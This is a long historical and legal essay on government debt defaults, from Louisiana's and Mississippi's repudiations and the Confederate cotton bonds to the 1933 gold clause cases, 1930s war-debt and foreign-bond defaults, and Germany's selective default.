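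Louisiana's Reconstruction government had tried to rule out repudiation. In 1874 it persuaded creditors to exchange old bonds for new ones worth 60 per cent as much. It issued about $12 million of the new bonds, according to vLex's *State of Louisiana Elliott v. Jumel Elliott v. Wiltz*, and amended the constitution to declare them a contract that the state would "by no means and in no wise impair". In 1879, a new constitution cancelled the interest due in January 1880 and cut later payments. Louisiana had already collected the taxes for the January payment but spent the money on general expenses.

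Bernard Hans, a citizen of Louisiana, sued the state for $87,500 of unpaid interest. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1890, although the Eleventh Amendment does not mention suits by a state's own citizens and the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. In *Hans v. Louisiana*, available from Justia, the Court reasoned that nobody would have adopted the amendment if it had let citizens sue their own state while barring everyone else. The judges also relied on Alexander Hamilton's view that a nation's contracts with individuals "are only binding on the conscience of the sovereign". They noted that a state could agree to be sued but could withdraw its consent even while a case was in progress, as Arkansas had done to some extent in a suit over its bonds.

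Creditors did better when they could withhold money from a state than when they had to demand it. Virginia promised in 1871 that holders of certain bonds could use the interest coupons to pay their taxes, but later told its tax collectors to refuse them. In 1885 the Supreme Court protected a taxpayer who had offered coupons. He needed only protection from officials who tried to collect the tax again, not an order forcing Virginia to pay him.

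### Monaco's suit

The Eleventh Amendment does not mention suits by governments. In 1904 South Dakota, which had been given some North Carolina bonds, won a Supreme Court judgment on them. A historical article quoted by UNC Libraries calls this the only time bondholders' lawyers got around the amendment.

In 1933, holders of Mississippi's bonds gave $100,000 of them to the Principality of Monaco because their lawyers had advised them that only another state or a foreign government could sue. The families had waited about ninety years for payment. In 1934, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the case proceed. It reasoned that by joining the Union, the states had agreed to be sued by other states and the federal government, but not by foreign countries.

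Britain's Council of Foreign Bondholders pursued Mississippi for payment until the council closed in the late 1980s. By then it had recovered more from Moscow on some tsarist railway bonds than it ever did from Mississippi, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015). The council's former head estimated that, with interest, $7 million of Mississippi's bonds from 1841 would have been worth more than $10 billion by 1987.

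### The Confederacy's cotton bonds

The Confederacy, the government formed by the southern states that left the Union in 1861, also borrowed from Europeans. In March 1863 the Paris bank Emile Erlanger & Co. sold £3 million of Confederate bonds at 90 per cent of face value. The bonds paid 7 per cent interest and matured over twenty years, but their main attraction was the option to exchange them for cotton at sixpence a pound.

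A holder could exchange a £100 bond for 4,000 pounds of cotton, at 6 pence a pound. In Liverpool, where the war had pushed the price to about 21 pence, it would have sold for about £350. But during the war, the holder had to collect the cotton inside the Confederacy and get it past the Union's naval blockade. Most buyers were therefore betting that the South would survive and deliver the cotton after the war.

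This makes the bond's price hard to interpret. Suppose an investor expected to sell the cotton for 12 pence a pound after a southern victory, or £200 in all, and to get nothing after a defeat. Ignoring interest, a price of £90 would imply a 45 per cent chance of victory. If the investor expected 18 pence a pound, the same price would imply a 30 per cent chance. Confederate agents also secretly bought bonds in the spring of 1863 to support the price.

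Oosterlinck and Weidenmier avoided the cotton problem by studying Confederate gold bonds traded in Amsterdam. They estimated that investors gave the South about a 42 per cent chance of winning before its defeats at Gettysburg and Vicksburg in July 1863, and about 15 per cent by the end of the year. The odds did not recover much in 1864, although the price of the cotton bonds roughly doubled between December 1863 and September 1864.

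Weidenmier found that the Confederacy paid interest on the cotton bonds until March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. By then, hyperinflation had destroyed much of the value of its debts to its own people. Weidenmier sees the interest payments as evidence that the threat of trade sanctions can make a state pay, since the South depended on selling cotton to Europe and buying supplies there.

The war ended that spring. Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1868, forbids the United States or any state to pay the Confederacy's debts or any others incurred to support the rebellion. It also bars compensation for the loss or emancipation of slaves, and declares all such debts and claims "illegal and void". The same section protects the federal government's own debt.

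### When the borrower ceases to exist

Mississippi could have paid its creditors at least something but chose not to. They could still hope that voters would change their minds, and some families kept their bonds for generations. The Confederacy's creditors lost their money because the borrower ceased to exist. A good repayment record could not protect them, and neither could the promise of cotton once the Union army controlled the territory where it grew.

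The Union had little reason to repay people who had financed the Confederacy. Refusing did not damage the federal government's reputation with its own lenders, because it had never borrowed the money. Repaying the Confederacy's lenders would also have encouraged Europeans to finance another rebellion.

The southern states survived the war, but Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment barred them from paying their own war debts. They chose not to pay the Reconstruction debts, and later legislatures could have reversed that decision. Russia also survived under new rulers, and it eventually settled with its French bondholders to restore its credit. No Confederate government survived that might need to do the same.

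## The 1933 gold clause abrogation and the Supreme Court

The Fourteenth Amendment, which voided the Confederacy's debts, also protects the federal government's own debt, whose validity "shall not be questioned". In June 1933 Congress nevertheless cancelled the promise to pay in gold that nearly all long-term federal bonds contained, and holders lost 41 per cent of the gold value the government owed them. The United States could have paid, and it went on borrowing almost as easily as before.

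### What the gold clause promised

The official price of gold had been $20.67 an ounce since 1834. Lenders who feared that a later government would put less gold into the dollar asked for a gold clause, which required repayment in coin "of the present standard of value". This meant the original weight of gold or enough currency to buy it.

Railways, power companies, cities and mortgage borrowers used gold clauses, and federal law required them in new government bonds. *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* (Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin, 2015) cites the Roosevelt administration's estimate that $120 billion of debt had gold clauses, including $20 billion owed by the government. National income was a little over $66 billion.

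### From the gold order to devaluation

President Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, during a banking panic. On 5 April he ordered people and businesses to hand over their gold by 1 May, with some exceptions, in exchange for other money at the existing price. Two weeks later he stopped gold exports, and the dollar fell 9.8 per cent against the pound in a day. He wanted to raise farm prices, which had collapsed in the Depression. On 12 May Congress allowed him to cut the gold content of the dollar by up to half, which would raise the price of gold to as much as $41.34 an ounce.

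If Roosevelt had devalued the dollar while gold clauses were in force, every debtor bound by one would have owed more dollars. On 5 June Congress therefore passed a joint resolution that declared the clauses "against public policy" and let debtors repay "dollar for dollar" in any legal currency. The resolution applied to existing and new contracts, including the government's own bonds. Justice James McReynolds later pointed out in *Gold Clause Cases* that only a month before the resolution, the Treasury had sold more than $550 million of notes that promised gold coin, although it had already withdrawn the coin from circulation.

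That autumn the government bought newly mined gold at rising prices, from $29.01 an ounce in October to $34.06 at the end of December. On 31 January 1934 Roosevelt fixed the price at $35. The Treasury's gold was now worth 69 per cent more in dollars, and the Treasury recorded a profit of $2.8 billion.

### What Perry lost on a $10,000 bond

A man named Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty bond, one of those Americans bought in 1918 to pay for the First World War. The Treasury called it for repayment in April 1934. Perry asked for 10,000 gold dollars of the old weight. When the Treasury refused, he asked for the same amount of gold or $16,931.25 in currency, but the Treasury offered $10,000.

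$10,000 was worth about 484 ounces of gold at the old price and about 286 at the new one, so Perry was short by 198 ounces, or $6,931.25.

Whether Perry lost purchasing power depends on what his payment is compared with. By the government's consumer price index, prices in May 1934 were about a sixth lower than in October 1918, so someone repaid $10,000 could buy roughly a fifth more with it than when they lent it in 1918. But if the Treasury had kept the bond's promise to pay in gold, Perry could have bought 69 per cent more than he did.

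### Whether this was a default

The United States has missed some debt payments even leaving aside 1933. *Levers of Default* describes how the Treasury failed to pay some interest after the War of 1812, and in 1979 paid about 4,000 small investors late because of a back-office breakdown. Yet American officials have often said that the country has never defaulted, and in 2011 the White House press secretary, Jay Carney, said it had "never, ever missed a payment".

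The case against calling 1933 a default is that the government paid every dollar on time. The government argued then that it had not repudiated any contract, because gold payments had already stopped and Congress had only made clear that creditors could not choose the kind of money they received. A bondholder who wanted only dollars lost nothing, and prices had fallen so far that few could complain of inflation.

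Edwards and colleagues reply that the government changed the terms without its creditors' consent and imposed a loss on them close to the average in other defaults. Reinhart and Rogoff also list the episode as a default. Justice Harlan Stone, who voted for the government, called its refusal to pay "a repudiation of its undertaking".

Edwards and colleagues have the better argument. The clause was meant to protect lenders from a fall in the dollar's gold value, and Congress cancelled it just before causing that fall. Congress also acknowledged the loss when the creditor was another government. In June 1934 it authorised a credit of $23.9 million to the Philippines, then an American territory, to cover the lost gold value of its deposits in American banks.

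The government could have kept its promise, since a creditor could have accepted paper dollars in place of gold. About $12 billion of federal gold-clause bonds remained by early 1935, so honouring the clause would have cost roughly $8 billion, adding nearly 30 per cent to the federal debt. But the Treasury had issued twice that amount in new bonds since May 1933. Private debtors were in more danger. A railway with $100 in income and $40 in interest to pay would have owed nearly $68 in interest, with no increase in income until fares or traffic rose.

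### Why Congress could cancel private gold clauses

The Supreme Court decided the gold clause cases on 18 February 1935, each by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote the main opinions.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co* (1935), a bondholder had presented a coupon for $22.50 of interest and demanded $38.10. Hughes ruled for the railway in four steps:

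1. The clause was a promise to pay money, with gold as the measure of its value. It was not a contract to deliver metal.
2. The Constitution gives Congress broad control of the currency, through its powers to coin money, borrow, tax and regulate trade.
3. Private parties cannot limit a power of Congress by making a contract first. A railway had once promised someone free travel in return for dropping a claim for damages, but it could not keep the promise after Congress banned free passes.
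4. The clauses interfered with Congress's policy. Railways and cities would collect their income in new dollars but owe their debts in old ones.

Norman's lawyers had argued that although Congress can fix weights and measures, it could not let someone who owed a bushel of wheat deliver half a bushel. Hughes's answer, in effect the fourth step, was that one contract measured in gold would do little harm, but $75 billion or more of them could defeat a national monetary policy. The Court would not second-guess Congress on how serious the problem was unless Congress had acted arbitrarily.

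The resolution even covered some bonds that let holders choose the currency of payment. Holders of St Louis Southwestern Railway bonds claimed the right to payment in Dutch guilders, which would have made their claim worth $37.3 million. The courts held that American law decided what the debtor owed and allowed them the face value of $21.6 million. Justice Black wrote the Supreme Court's 1939 opinion upholding that result.

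### Why Perry won the argument and got nothing

The government argued that it could also abrogate the gold clauses in its own bonds, because an earlier Congress could not stop a later one from regulating the currency. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Perry v. United States*. If Congress could change the kind of money it owed, Hughes reasoned, it could also change the amount, and the credit of the United States would be "an illusory pledge". Congress may override private contracts when they obstruct its policies, but its constitutional power to borrow includes the power to make a binding promise.

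Hughes found support in Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment. Its drafters had been thinking of the Union's Civil War debt, but he read it as a general principle that covered later bonds too and protected "whatever concerns the integrity of the public obligations". He therefore concluded that the joint resolution was unconstitutional as applied to Perry's bond.

Hughes then asked what Perry had lost, since a person who sues for breach of contract can recover only actual damages. Congress had lawfully restricted the ownership and export of gold. If the Treasury had given Perry gold coins, he could not have sold them abroad or on a free market at home, so they would have been worth only their face value to him. He had not shown any loss of buying power either. Hughes concluded that paying him $16,931.25 would be an "unjustified enrichment".

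The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *Nortz v. United States* (1935). Nortz held $106,300 of gold certificates, paper money that the Treasury promised to exchange for gold coin. Two weeks before the devaluation, he gave them up under protest for ordinary currency. He sued for another $64,334.07, based on a gold price of $33.43 an ounce. The Court replied that if he had received gold coins, he would have had to hand them over at once for the same $106,300.

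Hughes's treatment of damages is the weakest part of the rulings. In the railway case he had read the gold clause as protection against a fall in the dollar, but he measured Perry's loss as if the bond promised only coins. *Levers of Default* points out that damages for breach normally put creditors where they would have been if the debtor had performed the contract. Under that rule, Perry would have received $6,931.25 more.

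Stone also pointed out that no law stopped Perry from spending extra paper dollars. Only the joint resolution stopped the Treasury from paying them, so denying him the money seemed to treat the resolution as valid after all. Stone voted against Perry but refused to join the part of the opinion that declared the government's promise binding. He wrote that it would not help Perry to know that he had "an inviolable right" with no remedy.

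### The dissent and Roosevelt's plan

McReynolds wrote for the four dissenters, who would have enforced both the private and the public clauses. They did not dispute that Congress could regulate money, but argued that the plan's real purpose was to destroy debts. They quoted the senator behind the devaluation law, who had said it might transfer almost $200 billion from bank depositors and bondholders to others. They warned that if Congress could do this once, nothing would stop it from reducing the gold dollar to a single grain and cancelling the whole public debt with the profit.

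The government had cited 1834, when Congress cut the gold in the dollar by about 6 per cent and creditors had no claim. McReynolds answered that Congress had been trying to bring gold coins back into use, not to reduce debts. He objected most to the ruling on damages, which he wrote made default "both easy and safe", because the government had banned the gold it promised and then used the ban to show that Perry had lost nothing.

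The government had told the Court that defeat would mean going "back to chaos". Attorney General Homer Cummings estimated that it would add $69 billion to the country's public and private debts, which the dissenters thought was exaggerated. Roosevelt had prepared a speech announcing that he would not obey an adverse ruling because the economic damage would be too great. Officials reportedly also considered closing the stock exchanges. *Levers of Default* interprets Hughes's opinion as an attempt to avoid this confrontation. He upheld the principle that the government must keep its promises, but did not require Roosevelt to pay anything.

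Stone had remarked that Congress could end the dispute by withdrawing its permission to sue. Congress did so that August, barring new suits from 1936 onwards that sought more than face value on gold-clause bonds. Some holders whose bonds the Treasury had called for early repayment then demanded interest for the period after the call, in ordinary dollars. A call normally stops the interest, but they argued that this one was invalid because the Treasury had offered only paper money. Justice Cardozo, writing for the Court in 1937, ruled against them. The creditors therefore recovered only the face value of their bonds, with interest up to the date of the call.

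### How investors responded

According to the reputation theory, a government that breaks its promise so openly should find it harder to borrow. Edwards and colleagues tested this with Treasury records from 1930 to 1936 and daily bond prices they copied by hand from the *New York Times*.

They first looked at auctions of new Treasury debt. Investors applied for 5.23 times the amount on offer in the three years before the abrogation and 5.93 times in the three years after it. The Treasury was selling more long-term debt by then, so the economists adjusted for the type and size of each issue and several other features. They found no significant change in demand.

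Investors whose gold-clause bonds were coming due could take either cash or new bonds without the clause. They exchanged more than 80 per cent of these bonds for new ones. When the Treasury called $1.9 billion of Liberty bonds in October 1933, holders exchanged 91 per cent of them. Other things equal, cancelling the clause lowered the share exchanged by an estimated 7 percentage points, and calling a bond early lowered it by about 10 points.

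The economists compared five Treasury bonds that had gold clauses with five newer ones that did not. They adjusted the two groups so that investors would wait equally long, on average, for their money. The table shows how much more the bonds without the clause yielded, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Period | Average difference |
|---|---|
| August 1933 to devaluation | About 0 |
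| Devaluation to December 1934 | 4.8 |
| January 1935 to the rulings | Almost 9 |
| The rulings to May 1935 | 8.4 |

Eight basis points is $8 a year on a $10,000 bond. On the $16.5 billion of new debt that the Treasury had issued by early 1935, it would be about $13 million a year, which is trivial compared with the $8 billion that honouring the remaining gold clauses would have cost.

But this comparison probably misses part of the cost. The same government owed both groups of bonds after breaking its promise, so if investors had come to distrust the Treasury in general, both yields would have risen and the difference between them might not have changed. The difference mainly measures how much investors would pay for a chance that the clause would be restored. They kept paying even after the Court had ruled, perhaps because they hoped for a return to gold or a reversal by the Court.

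Treasury yields stayed fairly steady through 1933, which suggests that general distrust was limited. But yields on the dollar bonds that Britain, France and Switzerland had sold in New York fell by several percentage points within months, some to below zero. Edwards and colleagues interpret this as a flight from Treasuries to safer debt.

Another explanation is that investors expected these three governments to pay in gold or its value. A negative yield means buyers paid more than the total dollars the bond promised, which makes little sense unless they hoped to receive something worth more. Edwards and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because Britain had left the gold standard in 1931 and France left it in 1936. But investors in 1933 could not have known what France would do three years later. A stronger objection is that the bonds' prices rose by more than the dollar's devaluation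 could explain.

### Why the punishment was so light

Edwards and colleagues suggest that investors may have seen the abrogation as an excusable default, meaning one caused by a disaster beyond the debtor's control. Consumer prices had fallen by about a quarter since 1929, so the dollars creditors received bought much more than anyone had expected. Cancelling the gold clause denied creditors a further gain but left most of them no poorer than when they had lent. Tomz's theory of reputation also predicts a mild response to a default in a depression.

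The recovery that began in 1933 probably helped too. Lenders to a railway might prefer full payment in cheaper dollars to a claim in gold against a bankrupt company. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz thought the abrogation had discouraged business investment, but they offered no evidence.

Investors also had few better places to put their money. Cummings told the Court that thirty countries had passed drastic laws on finance, trade and money, and many governments had defaulted since 1930. Americans, who held the vast majority of Treasury debt, could no longer move their money into gold. Some may not have realised they had lost anything, since they were still owed the same number of dollars.

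Nobody has separated these explanations. The high rate of exchange fits an excusable default and a captive market equally well. The difference matters to creditors today. If investors forgave the United States because of the Depression, they would punish a default in good times much more severely. If they stayed because they had no better alternative, a dominant borrower could expect similar leniency whenever its rivals looked no safer.

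The domestic theory of repayment also looks weaker here than in most cases, because the government imposed the loss mainly on its own residents, whom the theory predicts it will protect. But the same law relieved farmers, homeowners and businesses of far larger private debts. A state may be willing to default on its own people when more of them gain than lose.

### The legal form of Treasuries today

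The US government no longer promises to repay Treasuries in gold. A federal statute pledges repayment "in legal tender", so most holders have no protection against later inflation. The closest equivalent to the gold clause is in Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, whose principal rises with consumer prices. They made up 7 per cent of the government's marketable debt in October 2025. When a government shutdown delayed the price index that month, the Treasury prepared to use a substitute.

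*Levers of Default* traces the terms of an ordinary Treasury to two documents. A regulation called the Uniform Circular sets the general rules, and a short announcement for each auction gives the details and prevails if the two conflict. Neither explains what counts as a default or what creditors can do about one.

*Perry* is still the only Supreme Court decision on whether the government can change its bonds after selling them. *Levers of Default* concludes that the president cannot do so alone and that the Constitution probably stops Congress as well. But under *Perry*, Congress may be able to get around this limit by using another valid power to make the promised payment less valuable and then arguing that creditors have suffered no damages.

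The president has much more freedom with new debt. Without a new law, the Treasury could add a clause that let the president postpone payments or extend a bond's life. Such a clause could spread quickly, because investors constantly replace maturing Treasuries with new ones. About $4.8 trillion, or 17 per cent of the debt, came due in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

The Treasury might be able to speed this up. A law dating from 1919 allows the government to redeem notes early with at least four months' notice, and notes are about half of the marketable debt. But the Federal Reserve's manual says notes cannot be redeemed early, so any attempt would probably end up in court. *Levers of Default* urges Congress to forbid any security that lets the executive change its main terms after the sale.

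Unlike Perry, investors could protect themselves by reading the new clause before buying. They would demand higher interest or refuse to buy, and a government that has to replace trillions of dollars of debt every few months could not ignore them for long. The clause would be most dangerous if investors had no good alternative or assumed that no president would ever use it.

### Proposals aimed at foreign holders

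Recent proposals have mostly concerned foreign creditors. In 2024 Stephen Miran, who later chaired President Donald Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, discussed ways to weaken the dollar and help American manufacturers. Investors called the plan the "Mar-a-Lago Accord". One idea was to press foreign governments to exchange their Treasuries for hundred-year bonds. Another was to withhold part of the interest owed to them as a "user fee".

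The exchange could cost holders a great deal without reducing the face value of their bonds. If the market interest rate is 4 per cent, a hundred-year bond that pays 2 per cent is worth only about $51 for every $100 of face value. *Levers of Default* predicts that markets will treat any exchange that pays creditors less than the government promised as a default, even if the government calls it voluntary.

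A fee on interest would resemble the tax that Turkey imposed on its existing bonds in 1999. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. Lawyers were unsure whether the increase would apply to interest on Treasuries, and Congress removed the provision before the bill became law.

By September 2026, law students at the University of Virginia were studying a more direct form of default. Axios' *An exercise in thinking about the unthinkable* describes their class, in which a fictional president wants to stop paying bondholders who are not citizens. Lee Buchheit, who advised Greece on its 2012 restructuring, told Axios that a government willing to use tariffs as punishment might be tempted to default on the bonds of one offending country. This would make sense only if the government could confine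 the default to that country without damaging the wider Treasury market or provoking retaliation. Buchheit called these conditions "Himalayan ifs" and does not think such a default is possible.

The last condition is especially hard to meet because foreigners can resell Treasuries to Americans unless the government freezes the targeted bonds without warning. A freeze would give other foreign holders a strong reason to sell before their own bonds were frozen, and unlike Americans in 1933, they could buy gold.

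## The 1930s defaults on war debts and foreign bonds

By June 1934, a year after Congress cancelled the gold clauses, Britain, France, Italy and eleven other governments had stopped paying the debts they owed the United States from the First World War and its aftermath. During the same decade, many Latin American and European governments defaulted on bonds that private investors had bought in New York and London. These investors had much less power than the American government, yet they generally recovered a larger share of their money.

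### What the Allies owed

The United States lent other governments just over $10 billion during and after the war. Britain borrowed about $4.3 billion, France $3.4 billion and Italy $1.6 billion. Britain had also lent heavily to its allies.

Between 1923 and 1930 the United States agreed new terms with fifteen countries, several of which had already missed payments. Most got about sixty years to pay. American negotiators left the principal largely intact but lowered the interest according to what they thought each country could afford. The average rate was about 3.3 per cent for Britain, 1.6 per cent for France and 0.4 per cent for Italy.

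*Sovereign Debt Relief and its Aftermath* (Reinhart and Trebesch, 2015) calculates how much the main debtors still owed in 1934. The last column shows the remaining payments discounted at 5 per cent a year.

| Debtor | Owed to the United States | Owed to Britain | Total, as share of national income | Present value, as share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $4.7 billion | – | 24.5% | 19.5% |
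| France | $4.0 billion | $3.4 billion | 52.2% | 25.1% |
| Italy | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion | 36.4% | 11.5% |
| Greece | $0.03 billion | $0.1 billion | 43.4% | 21.4% |

Italy's remaining payments were worth less than a third of their face value, so its creditors had given up most of their claim before it defaulted. Altogether, other governments owed the United States $11.7 billion, or nearly 18 per cent of American national income. They owed Britain $5.5 billion, more than Britain itself owed.

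The Allies expected to pay their war debts with money from Germany. The 1919 peace treaty required Germany to pay reparations for war damage, and the Dawes Plan of 1924 and the Young Plan of 1929 eased the terms. In the later 1920s Germany borrowed more abroad than it paid in reparations, much of it from American investors. American savings therefore went to Germany, then to France and Britain, and then back to the US Treasury. In 1922 Britain had linked reparations to war debts by announcing that it would collect from Germany and from its own allies only as much as it had to pay the United States. American officials denied that the two were connected.

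### From the Hoover moratorium to the general stop

In the spring of 1931 a banking crisis spread from Austria to Germany. On 20 June President Herbert Hoover proposed that all governments suspend reparations and war debt payments for a year, which would cost the United States about $250 million. Fifteen governments had agreed by 6 July. Congress approved the moratorium in December but declared that it would not accept any cancellation or reduction of the debts.

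At Lausanne in July 1932, Germany's creditors agreed to end reparations in return for one last payment, which Germany never made. They also suspended the war debts they owed one another. The whole arrangement depended on the United States reducing its own claims, but in November the US government refused even to postpone the instalments due on 15 December.

Britain paid its $95.5 million in gold, and Italy, Finland and several others also paid. The French government wanted to pay its $19 million, but parliament refused and the government fell. Belgium, Poland, Estonia and Hungary did not pay either.

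In June 1933 Britain and five other countries offered token payments, small sums that acknowledged the debt without meeting the instalment. Britain paid $10 million of the $76 million due, and in December it paid $7.5 million of $118 million. In June 1934 it owed about $262 million, made up of arrears and the new instalment, and paid nothing. Finland was the only debtor that paid that month.

### Why solvent democracies stopped paying

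France could easily have paid the $19 million due in December 1932, since its central bank held more than $3 billion in gold. Britain's instalments of about $180 million a year were roughly 1 per cent of its national income. Britain had to pay in dollars or gold, and high American tariffs limited what it could sell in the United States. But it kept paying private bondholders on time, so it was choosing which creditors to pay.

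The end of reparations made war debt payments to the United States very hard to defend in Britain and France. Many voters there regarded the loans as America's contribution to a shared victory in which their own countries had lost far more men. Their taxes would now have to go to a richer country, during a depression, while Germany paid them nothing.

The domestic theory of repayment fits this default well. The American government held the debt, so British and French banks and savers lost nothing when payment stopped, and no group of voters in either country had a strong reason to object.

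The default on war debts did no visible damage to the largest debtors' credit. Moody's, the rating agency, still rated France and Britain Aa or Aaa. Reinhart and Trebesch find this puzzling and suggest that ratings at the time may not have been very informative. But investors could reasonably expect a government to keep paying them even if it refused to repay another government's war loans.

### Why the strongest creditor did not collect

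The United States had the world's largest economy but few practical ways to collect the war debts. Courts still treated foreign states as immune from suit, and nobody seriously considered using force against Britain or France. Congress could have imposed special tariffs or seized British and French property, but both countries could have retaliated against American exporters and investors. Some American politicians suggested taking British islands in the Caribbean as payment, but Britain would not consider it.

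Americans also disagreed about whether they wanted the money. European governments could not spend the dollars they sent to the Treasury on American cotton and wheat, or use them to pay private American bondholders. Many bankers and exporters therefore favoured reducing the debts. Most of Congress did not, because the Treasury had funded the loans by selling Liberty bonds to the public, and American taxpayers would have to repay those bonds whether or not Europe paid.

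The US Treasury may have missed a chance to protect itself in the 1920s. The settlements entitled it to exchange the debts for bonds that it could sell to the public, but it never used this right. If it had sold the bonds widely, including to British and French residents, a default would have hurt private investors in several countries, some of whom could have voted against the defaulting government.

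### The Johnson Act

Congress responded to the missed payments with the Johnson Act of April 1934, named after Senator Hiram Johnson of California. The Act made it a crime in the United States to lend money to a foreign government that was in default to the US government, or to sell its new bonds. Johnson had also wanted to cover governments that had defaulted on private American bondholders, but the Roosevelt administration had the bill narrowed. Latin American governments that had defaulted only on private bonds were therefore free to borrow again if they could find lenders.

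The Act probably hastened the general halt in payments. The administration made clear that token payments would no longer keep a country out of default, so Britain faced the same penalty whether it paid $10 million or nothing.

The Johnson Act's ban on loans to defaulting governments mattered little until war began in 1939, because few of them were able or willing to borrow in New York. Britain and France then had to pay for American weapons by spending gold and selling investments. It is hard to say how much of this hardship the Johnson Act caused, since the Neutrality Act of 1939 also banned loans to countries at war. When Britain was running out of dollars in 1941, Congress got around both laws with Lend-Lease, under which the American government supplied the goods itself. In 1945 Congress exempted members of the IMF and the World Bank from the Johnson Act.

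Finland owed only $8.7 million, less than a thousandth of the total. Its reliability made it popular in the United States, and after the Soviet Union invaded in November 1939, the American government quickly lent it $10 million. Finland finished paying its war debt in 1976.

Neither the United States nor its debtors had much reason to cancel the unpaid war debts formally. An American president would have had to persuade Congress to give up the money openly. Britain had never disputed that it owed its debt, and repudiating it would have caused offence without saving any more money. France removed its debt from its books in 1938, while Britain kept its own in its official figures until the end of the Second World War. According to Reinhart and Trebesch, the US Treasury still listed the unpaid amounts in its accounts in 2015.

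### Growth after the write-off

Reinhart and Trebesch use the war debts to test whether debt relief helps an economy. Governments usually settle a default when their economies are already recovering, which makes relief look more effective than it is. The Hoover moratorium and the 1934 default avoid part of this problem because each took effect for many countries on a single date, whatever the state of their economies.

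Output per person in the defaulting countries grew by an average of 20 per cent in the five years after 1934. The economists compared the defaulters with European countries that received no relief, before and after both the Hoover moratorium of 1931 and the defaults of 1934. After 1934, annual growth in the defaulting countries was 4.7 percentage points higher than the comparison predicted. When the comparison group also included Asian and South American countries, the estimate fell to 2.2 points and was only weakly significant. The moratorium, which only postponed payments, had no clear effect on growth. The economists conclude that countries recover after creditors write off debt, but not after creditors only delay payment.

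This is weaker evidence for debt relief than it first appears. The debtors had paid very little since 1931, so the 1934 default freed hardly any cash. The default could have helped by removing the fear of future taxes, but if so, countries with larger debts should have gained more, and the study finds no such pattern. Austria was one of the fastest-growing countries after 1934, although its relief was only 1.7 per cent of national income.

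Britain is a particularly awkward case because, although the study counts it as receiving relief worth 24.5 per cent of its national income, it also lost claims on other governments worth 28.6 per cent. Countries were also leaving the gold standard and starting public works programmes in these years, though not all at the same time. Reinhart and Trebesch do not claim to have measured the separate effect of debt relief.

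### The defaults on foreign bonds

The private defaults began in Latin America. In 1930 Bolivian officials asked banks in New York for short-term loans but got none, and in 1931 Bolivia became the first Latin American country to default. Eichengreen and Portes (1989) describe three waves of default in *Dealing with Debt*. Nearly every South American country except Argentina stopped at least part of its payments in 1931. Southern and eastern Europe followed in 1932 and early 1933, and then Germany, the largest foreign borrower. According to *Alternative Outcomes of the Latin American Debt Crisis*, about two-thirds of Latin American countries defaulted during the decade.

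Most of these countries were much less able to pay than Britain or France. They owed fixed amounts of dollars or pounds and earned those currencies by exporting food and raw materials. Between 1928–29 and 1932–33, the export revenues of 41 such countries fell by about half, while American investors almost stopped lending. Chile's ratio of central government debt to annual exports rose from about one in the late 1920s to a peak of more than eight.

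Countries in similar trouble made different choices. Australia's government debt reached nearly seven times its annual exports, partly because it took over its states' debts, but it kept paying its foreign bondholders. *Debt and Default in the 1930s* (Eichengreen and Portes, 1985) used data on 22 countries to examine what distinguished defaulters. Countries defaulted on more of their debt if they owed more relative to their income, if their export prices fell further relative to their import prices, or if their budget deficits grew faster. Australia defaulted far less than these factors predicted, which Eichengreen and Portes tentatively attribute to its political and cultural ties to Britain.

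### Bondholder councils, buybacks and settlements

Many bondholders were people of modest means. The average purchase of foreign bonds in the United States in the 1920s was less than $5,000, and excluding the largest 4 per cent of holdings, the average holding of Chilean bonds was no more than $800. A person with $800 at stake had little reason to pay for negotiations that would also benefit every other holder.

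In Britain, the Council of Foreign Bondholders had negotiated for investors since 1868. American bondholders relied on temporary committees, which charged commissions, competed for members and made extravagant promises. A debtor government often could not tell which committee represented its creditors. In late 1933 the United States got a permanent non-profit body, the Foreign Bondholders Protective Council.

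Once a council had agreed on terms with the debtor, it recommended them to investors, who could accept by cashing a coupon at the new rate. Few of those who refused benefited, because the debtor had the council's approval and no reason to negotiate again. Holdouts in the 1930s also could not sue in New York as NML later did.

A government in default could also buy back its bonds at the low prices its default had caused. If its bonds traded at 20 per cent of face value, it could cancel $50 million of debt for $10 million. From 1935 Chile spent half of its earmarked income from copper and nitrates on reduced interest payments and half on buying back bonds. Germany let exporters use some of their foreign earnings to buy German bonds cheaply abroad and resell them at home for more, so the default in effect helped to subsidise German exports.

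Bondholder organisations publicly condemned buybacks because a government with money to buy bonds could have used it to pay interest. Eichengreen and Portes found that the organisations were privately willing to accept buybacks as part of a settlement. The purchases reduced the debt and removed some small creditors, but there is little evidence that buybacks affected bond prices much.

Settlements took years. South American governments in the economists' sample offered new terms between 1936 and 1948, and Bolivia did not settle its 1931 default until after the Second World War. The creditors' own governments sometimes pressed them to accept less. In 1942, when the United States wanted Mexico's support in the war, Mexico settled much older defaulted bonds for about a fifth of their face value.

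### Germany's selective default

In the summer of 1933 Germany stopped transferring interest payments abroad. It was short of foreign currency, but it still chose which foreigners to pay. After talks with creditors, it offered to pay them all part of what it owed. The Netherlands and Switzerland rejected the offer and threatened sanctions.

The threat was credible because both countries bought more from Germany than they sold to it. Suppose Dutch firms buy German goods worth 100 a year and sell Germany goods worth 60. The Dutch government can order importers to pay the 100 into a Dutch office instead of sending it to Germany. The office can use 60 to pay Dutch exporters and the other 40 to pay Dutch bondholders. Germany could retaliate by withholding the 60 it owes Dutch exporters, but the office would already have paid them.

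Germany gave in to the Dutch and Swiss threats. According to Eichengreen and Portes, it paid investors from both countries full interest on the two large loans it had raised under the Dawes and Young Plans, and 3.5 to 4.5 per cent in cash on most of their other bonds. Sweden, France and Belgium then made similar threats and got deals of their own. When the British Parliament began debating sanctions, Germany responded by sending a delegation to London, and within a month it had agreed to pay British holders of the Dawes and Young bonds in full.

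American bondholders did worse. The United States sold more to Germany than it bought, so it had no surplus of payments to seize, and it had more trade to lose. The State Department's policy was also to stay out of negotiations between bondholders and foreign governments. It did protest against the discrimination, but with little effect.

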